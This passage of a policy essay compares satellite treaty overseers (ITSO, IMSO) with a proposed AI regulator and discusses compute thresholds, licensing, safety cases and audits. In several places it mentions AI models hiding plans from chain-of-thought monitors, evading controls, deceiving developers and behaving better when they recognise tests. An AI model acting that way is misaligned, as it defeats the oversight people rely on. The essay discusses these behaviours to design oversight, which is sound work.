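Privatisation didn't end the suspicion that Intelsat had inherited an unfair advantage. In interviews for GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), some satellite companies told Congress's auditors that foreign telephone companies still preferred Intelsat because of long relationships and the shares they held in it. Intelsat replied that it did not seek preferential access and would refuse it, and most of the companies agreed that it took no active steps to get it. The FCC said the complaints were not specific enough to act on. Customers who had relied on an AI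 consortium for years might favour its former business for similar reasons, without anyone breaking a rule.

### The Public Services Agreement

ITSO oversees Intelsat mainly through a contract between them, the Public Services Agreement. Kullman signed it for both sides. According to ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining All Terms of Reference* (2025), a working-group paper, he signed for the treaty organisation as its Director General, a post he gave up moments later, and for Intelsat Ltd. as its chief executive.

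His double role may have mattered less than it seems, since the member governments had already settled the text through the Assembly. But that text said too little about who would pay for ITSO, what information Intelsat owed it, and what would happen if Intelsat did not comply.

ITSO began with funding for twelve years. After that, its Director General had to negotiate a budget "in good faith" with Intelsat's chief executive, using a formula based on what ITSO had spent in those twelve years. At first the two sides agreed on two three-year budgets, covering 2013 to 2019. Intelsat then went back to annual funding and, according to ITSO, paid much less than either the formula or the Assembly's approved budget required. From July 2025 it paid in monthly instalments. An overseer that doesn't know next year's budget can hardly plan an investigation or hire specialists for it.

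The agreement also required Intelsat to provide "sufficient" information but did not define the term. ITSO and Intelsat later agreed on what the company would send, but ITSO says Intelsat stopped honouring that arrangement as well.

Almost all of this comes from ITSO, which was preparing to negotiate with Intelsat's new owner and had reason to emphasise its grievances. ITSO says it doesn't know why the company changed course. One plausible reason is that Intelsat had large debts and was paying for a supervisor that none of its competitors had to fund. Two cooperation agreements from 2016 to 2018 suggest that relations were not always bad.

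### Arbitration and bankruptcy

ITSO invoked the agreement's arbitration clause in late 2019. It had a contingency fund of about $620,000 for disputes, which Intelsat had to top up only when a dispute arose. Intelsat filed for bankruptcy in May 2020, and the proceedings stopped the arbitration before a final ruling. ITSO believes it would have won. Some member states had to support ITSO financially while Intelsat was in bankruptcy, and in October 2025 it still owed them money.

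Intelsat went further and argued that the Public Services Agreement was an executory contract, one under which both parties still have duties to perform. American bankruptcy law lets a company drop such contracts if the court agrees. Dropping the agreement would have freed Intelsat from paying ITSO and from its obligations to serve poor countries and treat customers equally.

In 2005 Katkin had predicted that Intelsat's commitments to developing countries would survive a bankruptcy. They survived Intelsat's attempt to escape them, but no court ruled on whether the agreement was executory, so another owner could try the same argument. ITSO's working group has prepared replies. It points out that Intelsat still owes duties to ITSO under the agreement while ITSO owes none to Intelsat, and that Intelsat has no right to terminate it. It also cites Kullman's two signatures, an awkward fact about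 ITSO's origins, as evidence that the agreement was never an ordinary bargain between independent parties.

### What the United States added

Intelsat was bound by more than its contract. In November 2007, at the State Department's request, the FCC's *Order Proposing Modification* (2007) proposed adding conditions to the licences of certain Intelsat satellites. ITSO cites a 2008 FCC decision, alongside the treaty, as the reason Intelsat must have a Public Services Agreement. The American government was willing to support the overseer through its own licensing system. This matters because a bankrupt company may be able to escape a contract, but it cannot keep operating American-licensed satellites without a licence. For an AI regulator, the equivalent would be writing the safety duties into the development licence and the national law behind it, because duties that exist only in a technology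 licence would be easier to escape.

Orbital positions gave ITSO another possible source of leverage over Intelsat. INTELSAT's old positions and frequencies are known as the Common Heritage of its members, but the United States and the United Kingdom manage the registrations with the ITU. In March 2007 the Assembly approved an amendment under which, if Intelsat gave up a position, misused it or went bankrupt, only a company that had signed a Public Services Agreement would be allowed to use the position.

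The amendment did not come into force until 16 January 2017. Four days earlier, the government responsible for the position at 177° East asked the ITU to cancel the position's registration, according to ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)*. ITSO does not give a reason for the timing. Members had agreed on this safeguard almost ten years earlier but still lost the position. If a consortium's members wanted similar protection for its models and secure facilities, they would need it in force before the transfer.

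### The SES takeover and the proposed reforms

SES, a satellite company based in Luxembourg, completed its $3.1 billion purchase of Intelsat in July 2025. ITSO's *About us* page says that its oversight now extends to SES. When the FCC approved the purchase, it confirmed that SES would have to respect the ITSO treaty, the Public Services Agreement and the licence conditions. The working group wanted the United Kingdom to give the same confirmation, but the United Kingdom had not done so by October 2025.

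The group's proposals aim to fix most of the weaknesses that the dispute with Intelsat exposed. The group wants multi-year budgets, money for future arbitration, a faster arbitration procedure and, preferably, financial penalties for breaking the core principles. The American and British authorities would report twice a year on each orbital position and warn ITSO when one was at risk. ITSO would also keep a model agreement for any other company that took over a position, and a list of governments willing to replace the United States or the United Kingdom as manager of the registrations.

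Changes to the Public Services Agreement need SES's consent, so the company would have to agree to the penalties that ITSO might impose on it. Perhaps for this reason, the group also wants ITSO to rely less on supervision and more on cooperation. ITSO's *DG Contribution on WG Recommendations* (2026) says that SES "should be strongly encouraged" to sign a cooperation agreement. Cooperation may well give ITSO a steadier income, but ITSO will find it harder to ask for a fine if it needs SES's goodwill every year.

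### How IMSO came to oversee competitors

IMSO's role is now closer to that of a converted consortium, because it oversees competitors of Inmarsat, the business it came from. For years it oversaw only Inmarsat, which carried distress calls and safety messages for ships under the Global Maritime Distress and Safety System. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, recognised the American company Iridium as a second provider in 2018 and later China's BeiDou as a third.

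The International Maritime Organization's assembly sets the criteria for recognising satellite providers, and its Maritime Safety Committee decides whether to recognise each one. The International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO) assesses the applicant's system against them, signs a public services agreement with each recognised provider, and monitors its performance. One criterion is that the satellite network should be available at least 99.9% of the time, which allows a little under nine hours of interruption a year. IMSO's small directorate in London can check this from outage records, so it doesn't need to be able to build satellites.

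When Iridium applied, it had reason to wonder how IMSO would treat it, since IMSO had grown out of Inmarsat and Inmarsat was funding it. The division of work offered some reassurance. IMSO had no satellites or Inmarsat shares to protect, and a committee of governments with other sources of advice made the final decision. ITSO's working group recommends IMSO as a model and mentions no complaint from a rival about its neutrality, but this is weak evidence because the group was looking for examples of good relations between an overseer and a company. The recognition of an American and a Chinese competitor is better evidence that IMSO's history with Inmarsat did not keep others out.

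Because of the new providers, IMSO also had to revise its funding arrangements and settle what each company should contribute. According to ITSO, IMSO receives its money in full at the start of the year. Having several contributors also gives IMSO a protection ITSO has never had, because a dispute with any one of them would do less harm. A provider much larger than the rest could still cause trouble.

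### A brief comparison with EUTELSAT IGO

In 1979, INTELSAT approved EUTELSAT, a European satellite organisation, as one of the first separate systems. EUTELSAT transferred its business to a company in 2001, leaving a residual organisation, EUTELSAT IGO. The company and EUTELSAT IGO have since amended their public services agreement seven times, which ITSO attributes to a good working relationship. ITSO's Director General proposed changes to ITSO's own agreement in 2020, and five years later a working group was still discussing how to make them.

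Seven amendments show that this kind of contract can adapt when both sides want it to, but not who benefited, since a company will readily agree to an amendment that lightens its duties. Eutelsat has bought OneWeb, which operates a large group of low-orbit satellites, and ITSO's working group suggests studying how that purchase affected the overseer's role. A converted consortium would face the same problem if a licensee bought another developer or moved to a kind of AI system not foreseen in its original agreement.

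### Power, information and technical skill

All three overseers depend on agreements with the companies they watch, so their power depends on what else a company could lose. Intelsat could lose American licences. A maritime provider could lose recognition, and with it the customers who need an approved distress service. Neither ITSO nor IMSO can impose these penalties by itself. IMSO's position is stronger because recognition exists to ensure safety at sea, and the body that grants it already receives IMSO's assessments. ITSO has to persuade the American or British authorities to use powers they hold for many other purposes.

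ITSO lacks information in large part because it lacks technical resources. When INTELSAT privatised, its satellites and the people who ran them went to the private company, Intelsat. ITSO's website lists three people in its executive organ, who work for 149 member states. The working group reports that ITSO has had difficulty getting the ITU's weekly notices about satellite registrations, cannot see some coverage maps, and has relied on friendly member states for help. ITSO therefore depends partly on Intelsat to report on its own compliance, and has few ways to check what it is told.

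The group suggests a sensible compromise on commercial secrets. The American and British authorities would give totals in their twice-yearly reports, such as how many countries in a region Intelsat's satellites serve, and could put the details in a confidential annex for ITSO's Director General alone. An AI regulator could ask licensees to report in a similar way. But the totals would help little in judging a frontier model, and the regulator would need staff who could understand the annex.

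### Where the analogy fails

ITSO and IMSO oversee services whose failures people usually notice. A country that loses its satellite link can complain, and the company can often restore the connection. ITSO's arbitration could fail and its funding could shrink without causing a catastrophe. IMSO does protect lives, but it checks well-understood equipment against a measurable standard. An AI regulator, by contrast, might have only a few weeks to stop a dangerous training run, with no visible failure beforehand.

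Neither ITSO nor IMSO kept an operating arm, so they aren't evidence of how well a regulator would behave if it still had a laboratory. INTELSAT before 2001 is more relevant, though it was protecting its revenue and had no power to punish a rival. INTELSAT's competitors had also been launching satellites for more than a decade before it privatised, so regulators already had experience with competition, whereas an AI consortium would have to start licensing competitors as soon as its monopoly ended.

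The satellite organisations differ most from the proposed AGI regulator in their staffing. INTELSAT's engineers went with the business, leaving the overseer with lawyers, diplomats and a contract. Converting an AGI developer into a regulator would mean trying to keep the engineers while the business closed or went elsewhere, which none of these satellite organisations attempted.

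## How a development licence would work

If a converted consortium kept its engineers, they would spend much of their time on licence applications. The most detailed procedure they could borrow comes from a plan to stop frontier development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, possibly for decades. Developers could still carry out runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP if inspectors approved them first. A licensing regulator could use much the same process for larger runs.

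### What triggers a licence

Like most proposals, MIRI's draft treaty uses compute as the trigger. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. A developer can estimate compute in advance, and inspectors can compare the estimate with the chips on the premises. The draft also counts fine-tuning, and it sets a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that predate the treaty, because between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

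*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in several proposals and separates those for bans from those that trigger licensing or monitoring. The table below combines some of its figures with others from laws, the Intelsat draft and ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a plan for an American licensing agency.

| Training compute | Where the threshold appears | What happens above it |
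|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Prior approval and monitoring |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft | Ban |
| 10^25 FLOP | ControlAI | Training licence |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Extra duties, but no permission needed |
| 10^26 FLOP | US executive order of 2023, since revoked | Reporting |
| 10^27 FLOP | *Keep the Future Human* | Ban |
| 10^27 FLOP | Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Project's approval and oversight |

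Under the Intelsat draft, a company could train a model without permission using nearly a thousand times as much compute as MIRI's draft allows anyone. The main reason is that the thresholds have different purposes. MIRI's monitoring threshold is meant to help the coalition track how fast algorithms are improving. Sixteen H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power) would take about a week to reach it, so hobbyists would not cross it by accident. MIRI's ban starts a little below the compute used to train strong 2025 models such as DeepSeek-V3, to leave a margin for better algorithms. The Intelsat draft's 10^27 threshold protects a monopoly on AGI without restricting most other AI.

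Once a model exists, the regulator can measure its abilities directly. Under an American executive order of 2 June 2026, the government asks developers for up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. A classified benchmark of hacking ability determines which models qualify, and the director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder to train a model to do well on it, but also stops developers from planning. By mid-October the government had still not published its framework. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, nobody outside the government could be sure which models it covered.

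Licensing can also depend on intended use. ControlAI would require anyone building a product on a licensed model to get an "application licence" and declare the product's purpose and sector. Scher and colleagues instead use purpose to grant exemptions, for example for self-driving vehicles and medical technology, which could allow even training runs that would otherwise be banned. A regulator could reasonably use compute to decide who must apply before training, and measured capability and intended use to decide who must apply again before release.

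### How thresholds drift

A fixed compute threshold weakens as algorithms improve. If a capability takes C FLOP today and algorithmic progress divides the compute needed by r each year, it will take C/r^t after t years. Suppose it takes 10^27 FLOP now. After three years it will take about 3.7 x 10^25 FLOP if r is 3, or about 4.6 x 10^24 if r is 6. ControlAI's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would still cover a model with that capability at the slower rate, but at the faster rate a developer could train one without a licence.

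Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. They assume the sixfold rate to show what happens if progress is faster. Even a correct average could mislead a regulator, because progress comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Forethought's note describes a far more extreme scenario, an "intelligence explosion" in which efficiency improves by five orders of magnitude within a year. By the end of that year, the compute needed for a capability that had required 10^27 FLOP would fall to MIRI's monitoring line.

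MIRI's draft would ban research into better algorithms so that thresholds go out of date more slowly. A converted consortium would license companies that profit from such research, so it should expect thresholds to go out of date faster than they did under the monopoly. In an emergency, MIRI's draft would let the head of the technical body lower a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it.

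Lower thresholds are harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, mainly from its cooling equipment. With 1,000 H100s, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. If algorithms improved sixfold each year, a model that once took 10^27 FLOP to train would take about 4.6 x 10^24 FLOP after three years. Running at full speed, 1,000 H100s could complete that training in under two months, in a building that looks ordinary from above. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Still, a regulator that tracked chips from the factory would be much better placed than one that had to find them later.

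### What the applicant submits

Under MIRI's draft, the applicant hands over its training code, training data and an estimate of the compute it will use. Officials examine the data under supervision and may not take copies away. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and agree in advance on small changes that the developer may make during the run. ControlAI instead asks for a plan for managing the risks of the model's intended use, including how to shut it down.

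These documents would describe what the developer intends to do, but the developer would also have to argue, in a safety case, that doing it is safe enough. Suppose a company wants to train a model with 3 x 10^27 FLOP for drug research, and claims that the model will not be able to carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. It offers as evidence five smaller models trained on similar data, whose hacking scores rose slowly with size. The weak point is the extrapolation from small models to a large one, so the company could promise to test the model after each tenth of the training and stop if it scored well above the prediction. It would also have to show that nobody could steal the model during training.

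After training, the company can replace its predictions with test results. It should therefore resubmit the safety case before release, and the regulator should be free to change its decision.

### Permission to train, deploy and release weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. When a company deploys a model over the internet, it keeps the weights and can switch the service off. If it publishes them, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using models whose weights are already public, and would try to prevent only large modifications to them.

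A regulator can pause a training run or withdraw a deployed model, but it cannot recall published weights. This is a good reason to require separate permissions for training, deployment and releasing weights, with the strictest conditions on releasing weights. Permission to train should still not be a formality, since a model can escape or be stolen before anyone deploys it.

Forethought's draft treats deploying a model and releasing its weights as separate major decisions, each needing two-thirds of the votes. Approving a member's training run is not on its list of major decisions, so that would apparently need only a simple majority, which the United States could supply alone. National law would need to cover weight release explicitly because, as LawAI points out, American export rules generally do not apply to software that a developer has made freely available to the public.

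### The decision and its two errors

The regulator can err by licensing a dangerous system or by refusing a safe one. Better tests reduce both errors, but for any given set of tests, a rule that makes one error less likely usually makes the other more likely.

Some of the evidence will be hard to interpret. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Righetti argues that a model that cannot do something dangerous on a test is probably safe in that respect, but a model that does well is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions correctly but still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

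Suppose a regulator receives 100 applications. The evidence clearly shows that 55 of the systems are safe and 5 are dangerous, but it is inconclusive for the other 40, of which 36 are in fact safe and 4 are dangerous. The regulator must license all 40 if it has to prove danger, and refuse all 40 if applicants have to prove safety. Putting the burden on applicants therefore means refusing nine safe systems for each additional dangerous one kept out. This is worthwhile if licensing a dangerous system does more than nine times as much harm as refusing a safe one. That is clearly true of a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but it might not be true of a model with more limited dangers, for which the burden could reasonably shift to the regulator.

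Requiring more people to approve a run can stop more dangerous runs, but it can also block more safe ones. Under MIRI's draft, an American and a Chinese inspector must both approve a run in writing. Suppose each inspector approves 20% of dangerous runs and 90% of safe ones. If they judge independently, both will approve only 4% of the dangerous runs, but also only 81% of the safe ones. In practice the inspectors might share blind spots, which would weaken the protection, or one might block a safe run to hold back the other country's companies.

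Regulators also have a reason to refuse too many licences. If they license a system that then causes a disaster, the public will know who approved it, but few people will notice the medicines that a refused system might have helped to discover. Publishing refusals and reviewing a sample of them later would make these missed benefits easier to see.

### Conditions, renewal and withdrawal

A licence would come with conditions, which are useful only if someone can check whether the developer meets them. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that independent auditors could verify limits on both development and deployment. MIRI's technical body could demand copies of a model at any stage of training. If it saw worrying behaviour, it could pause that run or every run of the same kind. Licensees would sometimes have to stop because of a problem at another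 laboratory, which makes sense when they use the same method.

The regulator could set security rules for computer systems, buildings and staff, as ControlAI proposes. Forethought's draft goes further for the project's own data centres by giving the leaders of all the founding countries a switch to shut them down. Private licensees would probably resist giving nine governments such a switch, but the regulator could at least require licensees to have their own and test it.

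Conditions on deployment might limit who can use a model. In July 2026, the American government was already dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned that government influence over early access could be used against companies in conflict with the administration (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). Written criteria for choosing customers would make such abuse easier to challenge.

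A training licence can end with the training run, but a deployed model's licence needs periodic renewal because people find new ways to use the model and to break its safeguards. Under ControlAI's proposal, the regulator would automatically approve applications that are substantially similar to existing licences and bring no significant gain in capability. This would save time, but a developer could make a series of small changes and call each one insignificant. Ten successive improvements of 5% compound to about 63%. The regulator should therefore compare each new version with the last one it examined in full.

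The regulator also needs the power to suspend a licence within hours in an emergency. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that people could get around Fable's safeguards. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer.

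The order worked quickly, but Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised it as an arbitrary licensing regime with no formal tests or agreed thresholds. Because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether it was acting for safety reasons. A better procedure would still allow the 90 minutes, but would require the regulator to identify the failed condition. The suspension would lapse after, say, thirty days unless the regulator had heard the company and confirmed the decision. Permanent revocation would require a full hearing, and would also have to deal with the model's weights, which the company would still have after losing its licence.

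### Whether licensing protects incumbents

Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and safety staff over more revenue than a newcomer can, and they benefit while a competitor waits for a licence. ControlAI suggests funding its regulator with fees from the companies it regulates, but a flat fee would burden a start-up far more than OpenAI. MIRI's list of approved techniques would create another barrier, because a company with a new method would first have to get it onto the list, while existing developers carried on with theirs.

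At the highest thresholds, paperwork is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. Completing a 10^27 FLOP run in a year would take roughly 32,000 of them at full speed, costing about $1 billion, and few companies that could afford this would be deterred by a licence application. But if algorithms improved sixfold each year, after three years the same capability would need only about 150 chips, costing less than $5 million. Many more companies could then afford to train the model, and the licence might well become the largest barrier, so the objection gets stronger as thresholds fall.

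MIRI's draft sets tiers, requiring no approval below 10^22 FLOP and letting the technical body presume approval for some safe uses above that threshold. This protects most useful work but doesn't help a small company that wants to compete at the frontier.

Deadlines would help that company more, as long as the law specifies what happens when the regulator misses one. Automatic approval would let dangerous systems through whenever the regulator was short of staff, and automatic refusal would make the deadline worthless to applicants. The law could instead require the regulator to refund the fee and explain the delay publicly. There is also commercial pressure to shorten deadlines. An earlier draft of the American order allowed 90 days for reviewing a model, and the final version allows up to 30.

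The regulator should also give applicants written reasons for a refusal. A newcomer could then fix the problem or appeal, and compare its treatment with that of an established company. The regulator might have to keep some details secret, such as exactly how a model helped with a weapon, but it could give them to an appeal panel.

### The first licensing round

When the monopoly ends, nobody outside the consortium will have legally trained a model above the threshold. If the regulator required a record of safe operation at that level, only the consortium's laboratory could qualify, assuming it stayed open. The problem would be smaller under the Intelsat draft, because private contractors would have built the project's models and could cite that work.

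Even the consortium's safety record would be weaker evidence than it looked. If each frontier run had a 26% chance of an accident, ten runs in a row would still be accident-free about 5% of the time, so a record of ten safe runs could not rule out an accident rate nearly that high. The consortium would also have built its record without competitors, so the record would be a poor guide to how carefully it, or a company that took over its laboratory, would work under commercial pressure.

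Newcomers could offer a record from smaller runs. Companies that had trained between MAGIC's two thresholds, for instance, would have years of audits by national authorities. The regulator could first let them train at three times the old limit, then triple the limit after each safe run. Going from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP would take seven runs, or about three and a half years at two runs a year. A company could reach 10^27 sooner by licensing a design that the consortium had already tested, but it would then depend on the consortium, and any flaw in the design might affect every licensee.

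The consortium's laboratory should have to apply for a licence too, and outside experts should review its safety case. If its existing models kept their approval automatically, the laboratory could keep selling them while other developers waited for approval.

If 30 organisations applied at once and each review took ten people three months, a regulator with 100 reviewers would need nine months to finish. Handling applications in order of arrival would give the earliest applicants a six-month lead over the last. Announcing every decision on the same day would be fairer, but all the successful applicants could then start training at once, creating the kind of race the monopoly was supposed to prevent. The regulator could avoid this by drawing lots for staggered starting dates.

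## Setting safety standards and auditing licensees

Besides staggering when licensees begin training, the regulator would need to set safety standards and check that licensees meet them. It could start from the consortium's own safety rules, but the consortium's researchers would have written those for colleagues who could ask what a rule meant.

### From laboratory practice to a general rule

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. But if they train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, it may learn to hide its plans. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, therefore praised OpenAI for not training its models this way.

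Suppose the consortium has the same practice and wants licensees to follow it. A prescriptive standard would require every model to write out its reasoning, and require the developer to monitor all of that reasoning and never train against it. A performance standard would instead require a result, such as detecting at least 95% of a model's attempts to get around its controls, and let the developer choose the method.

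Inspectors can use code and logs to check compliance with the prescriptive rule. But a newcomer might build a drug-design system from several narrow models, with ordinary software passing results between them. This system would break the rule because no part of it writes out its reasoning, even though it may be far easier to control than one general model. A general model whose written reasoning was misleading would comply. The consortium could exclude the newcomer unintentionally, by basing the rule on what worked for its own models.

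A performance standard would let the newcomer in, but only if someone can measure the result. IMSO can check a satellite network's availability from outage records, but nobody can yet measure how often a model deceives without being detected. Prescriptive rules therefore make sense where the method is well understood, as in security, where the regulator might require two people to approve any copying of a model's weights. For a model's behaviour, the regulator could prescribe a default method and let applicants show that another works at least as well. A panel from outside the consortium should judge these claims, because the consortium's staff would be comparing the newcomer's method with their own. Belgium's telephone monopoly had a similar conflict of interest when it approved telephones that competed with the ones it supplied.

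To turn its practices into standards, the consortium would have to record the purpose of each practice and the evidence for it, and drop whatever depends on its own designs. It could then test each draft standard on a range of outside models, including some with known faults. If a faulty model passed or a sound one failed, the draft would need more work. Licensees would comment before the standard took effect, and a fixed review date would keep it from remaining in force after the technology it was written for had been replaced.

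Illinois instead lets companies write much of the standard themselves. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, a law signed in July 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework covering specified subjects, including their thresholds for catastrophic risk, the protection of model weights and the risks of using models internally. Auditors then check whether each company follows its framework. This suits companies with very different designs, but a company that promises little can comply easily. A licensing regulator could start with such frameworks but would also need minimum requirements.

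### Safety knowledge that is dangerous to share

A thorough test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may contain much of what that person would need to know. A competitor might learn how to train very capable models from an explanation of why one training method produces deceptive ones. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. The first is a much better reason for secrecy, but a company may be tempted to cite it when its real reason is the second.

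The regulator could publish most of what licensees need to plan their work, such as the purpose of each standard, the result it requires and its deadline. It could announce, for example, that a model's weights must withstand a month of attempted theft by a professional team, without disclosing the team's methods.

Licensees would need other information in more detail, including how a particular safeguard failed. The regulator could show this to named, vetted employees on secure premises. Vetting takes time and would favour companies that already employ people with government clearances. The employees would also remember what they had learned when they went back to designing models.

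The regulator can keep its most sensitive tests secret even from the companies that have to pass them. A licensee would bring its model to a sealed facility, where the regulator would run the tests and report only the result. The regulator would have to limit retakes. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten. Even a refusal without reasons can reveal information. If every application that uses a certain training method fails, competitors may guess that the method produces unusually capable models.

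For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a single report after the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose. A regulator could also require private reports followed by a public one, but someone other than the licensee should make the final decision on what stays secret.

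### What an audit would involve

In the earlier example of a company that wants to train a drug-research model with 3 x 10^27 FLOP, the auditors would begin with the company's compute records. If it has 500,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and uses them at 40% of their capacity, the run should take about 174 days. If the electricity and chip logs show that the chips were equally busy for 240 days, the company would have to explain the extra 66 days, which is enough time for a second training run of more than 10^27 FLOP. The explanation might be innocent, such as failed experiments or running other models, and the auditors could check it against the job logs.

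The auditors would then need access to the model during development as well as to the finished version. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also do serious damage inside the company long before release, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. The auditors should therefore be able to examine copies saved during training and choose which ones.

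Employees can tell auditors where to look. Interviews should be private, and the law should protect employees who volunteer information. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three people who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, which would make an audit less effective.

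Capability tests measure what a model can do, and alignment tests check whether it does what its developers intend. For capability tests, auditors need a version without the usual safeguards, because a refusal to answer reveals little about what the model can do. They also need the ordinary version, because customers will use it. Alignment tests are harder to interpret because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Auditors can compare its behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary work inside the company.

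A security inspection would cover everyone and everything that can reach the weights. The auditors might find that forty people can copy the weights when the licence allows ten. They should also try to steal them, because a company can have excellent written procedures that nobody follows.

The auditors would compare the company's incident reports with its raw logs. In Illinois, developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a controlled test, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. According to Hunton, the 72 hours begin when the company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Because the deadline depends on what the company has learned, auditors would have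 to search a sample of logs for incidents it had missed.

After the audit, the regulator would set a deadline for fixing each serious problem, then repeat the test that exposed it. If the company had not fixed the problem, the regulator could restrict or suspend its licence. The regulator should also ask other licensees whether they use the same method, without naming the company that had the problem.

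### Inspectors and private auditors

Public inspectors would have the clearest authority. They could enter a data centre without negotiating a contract, and their pay would not depend on the company's satisfaction. But it would be hard to find enough qualified people and keep their skills current. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027, and over 200 by 2030. If each review took five inspectors two months, reviewing 200 models in a year would require about 170 inspectors.

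Accredited private auditors could take on some of this work, and Illinois will be the first to test this. Its law requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they train models with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The revenue threshold leaves a large gap, because a well-funded laboratory with no products could train the most capable model in the world without needing an audit. A licensing regulator should therefore base the audit requirement on compute or capability alone.

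The law sets standards for auditors' expertise and financial conflicts of interest, and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*. Even the higher penalty is at most 0.6% of a covered company's annual revenue, compared with up to 3% under the EU's AI Act. Law firms differ on whether officials receive the full audit reports. According to the National Law Review, the full reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, but Hunton's summary could mean that officials get a redacted version. A regulator that saw only redacted reports would struggle to tell careful auditors from lenient ones.

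The first provisions of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, but its audits don't begin until 2028. California's 2025 frontier AI law, on which Illinois based much of its own, requires safety frameworks and incident reports but not independent audits. New York's law doesn't require independent audits either. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, describing the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents, but only after something has gone wrong.

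At the federal level, audits are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the findings. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not create a common auditor or specify how to test a model. It leaves the companies to develop standards together, but states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

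By early December the accord had deadlines but few results. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards, and could easily pick firms that suit the standards they want.

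### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for an extended period, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised such evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised the same. By December both companies had begun embedding evaluators, but on quite different terms.

Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing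 the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs approval to publish.

These terms are generous for a voluntary arrangement, but excluding architecture would be a serious problem for a regulator, because its inspectors could not confirm that a licensee had built the design described in its safety case.

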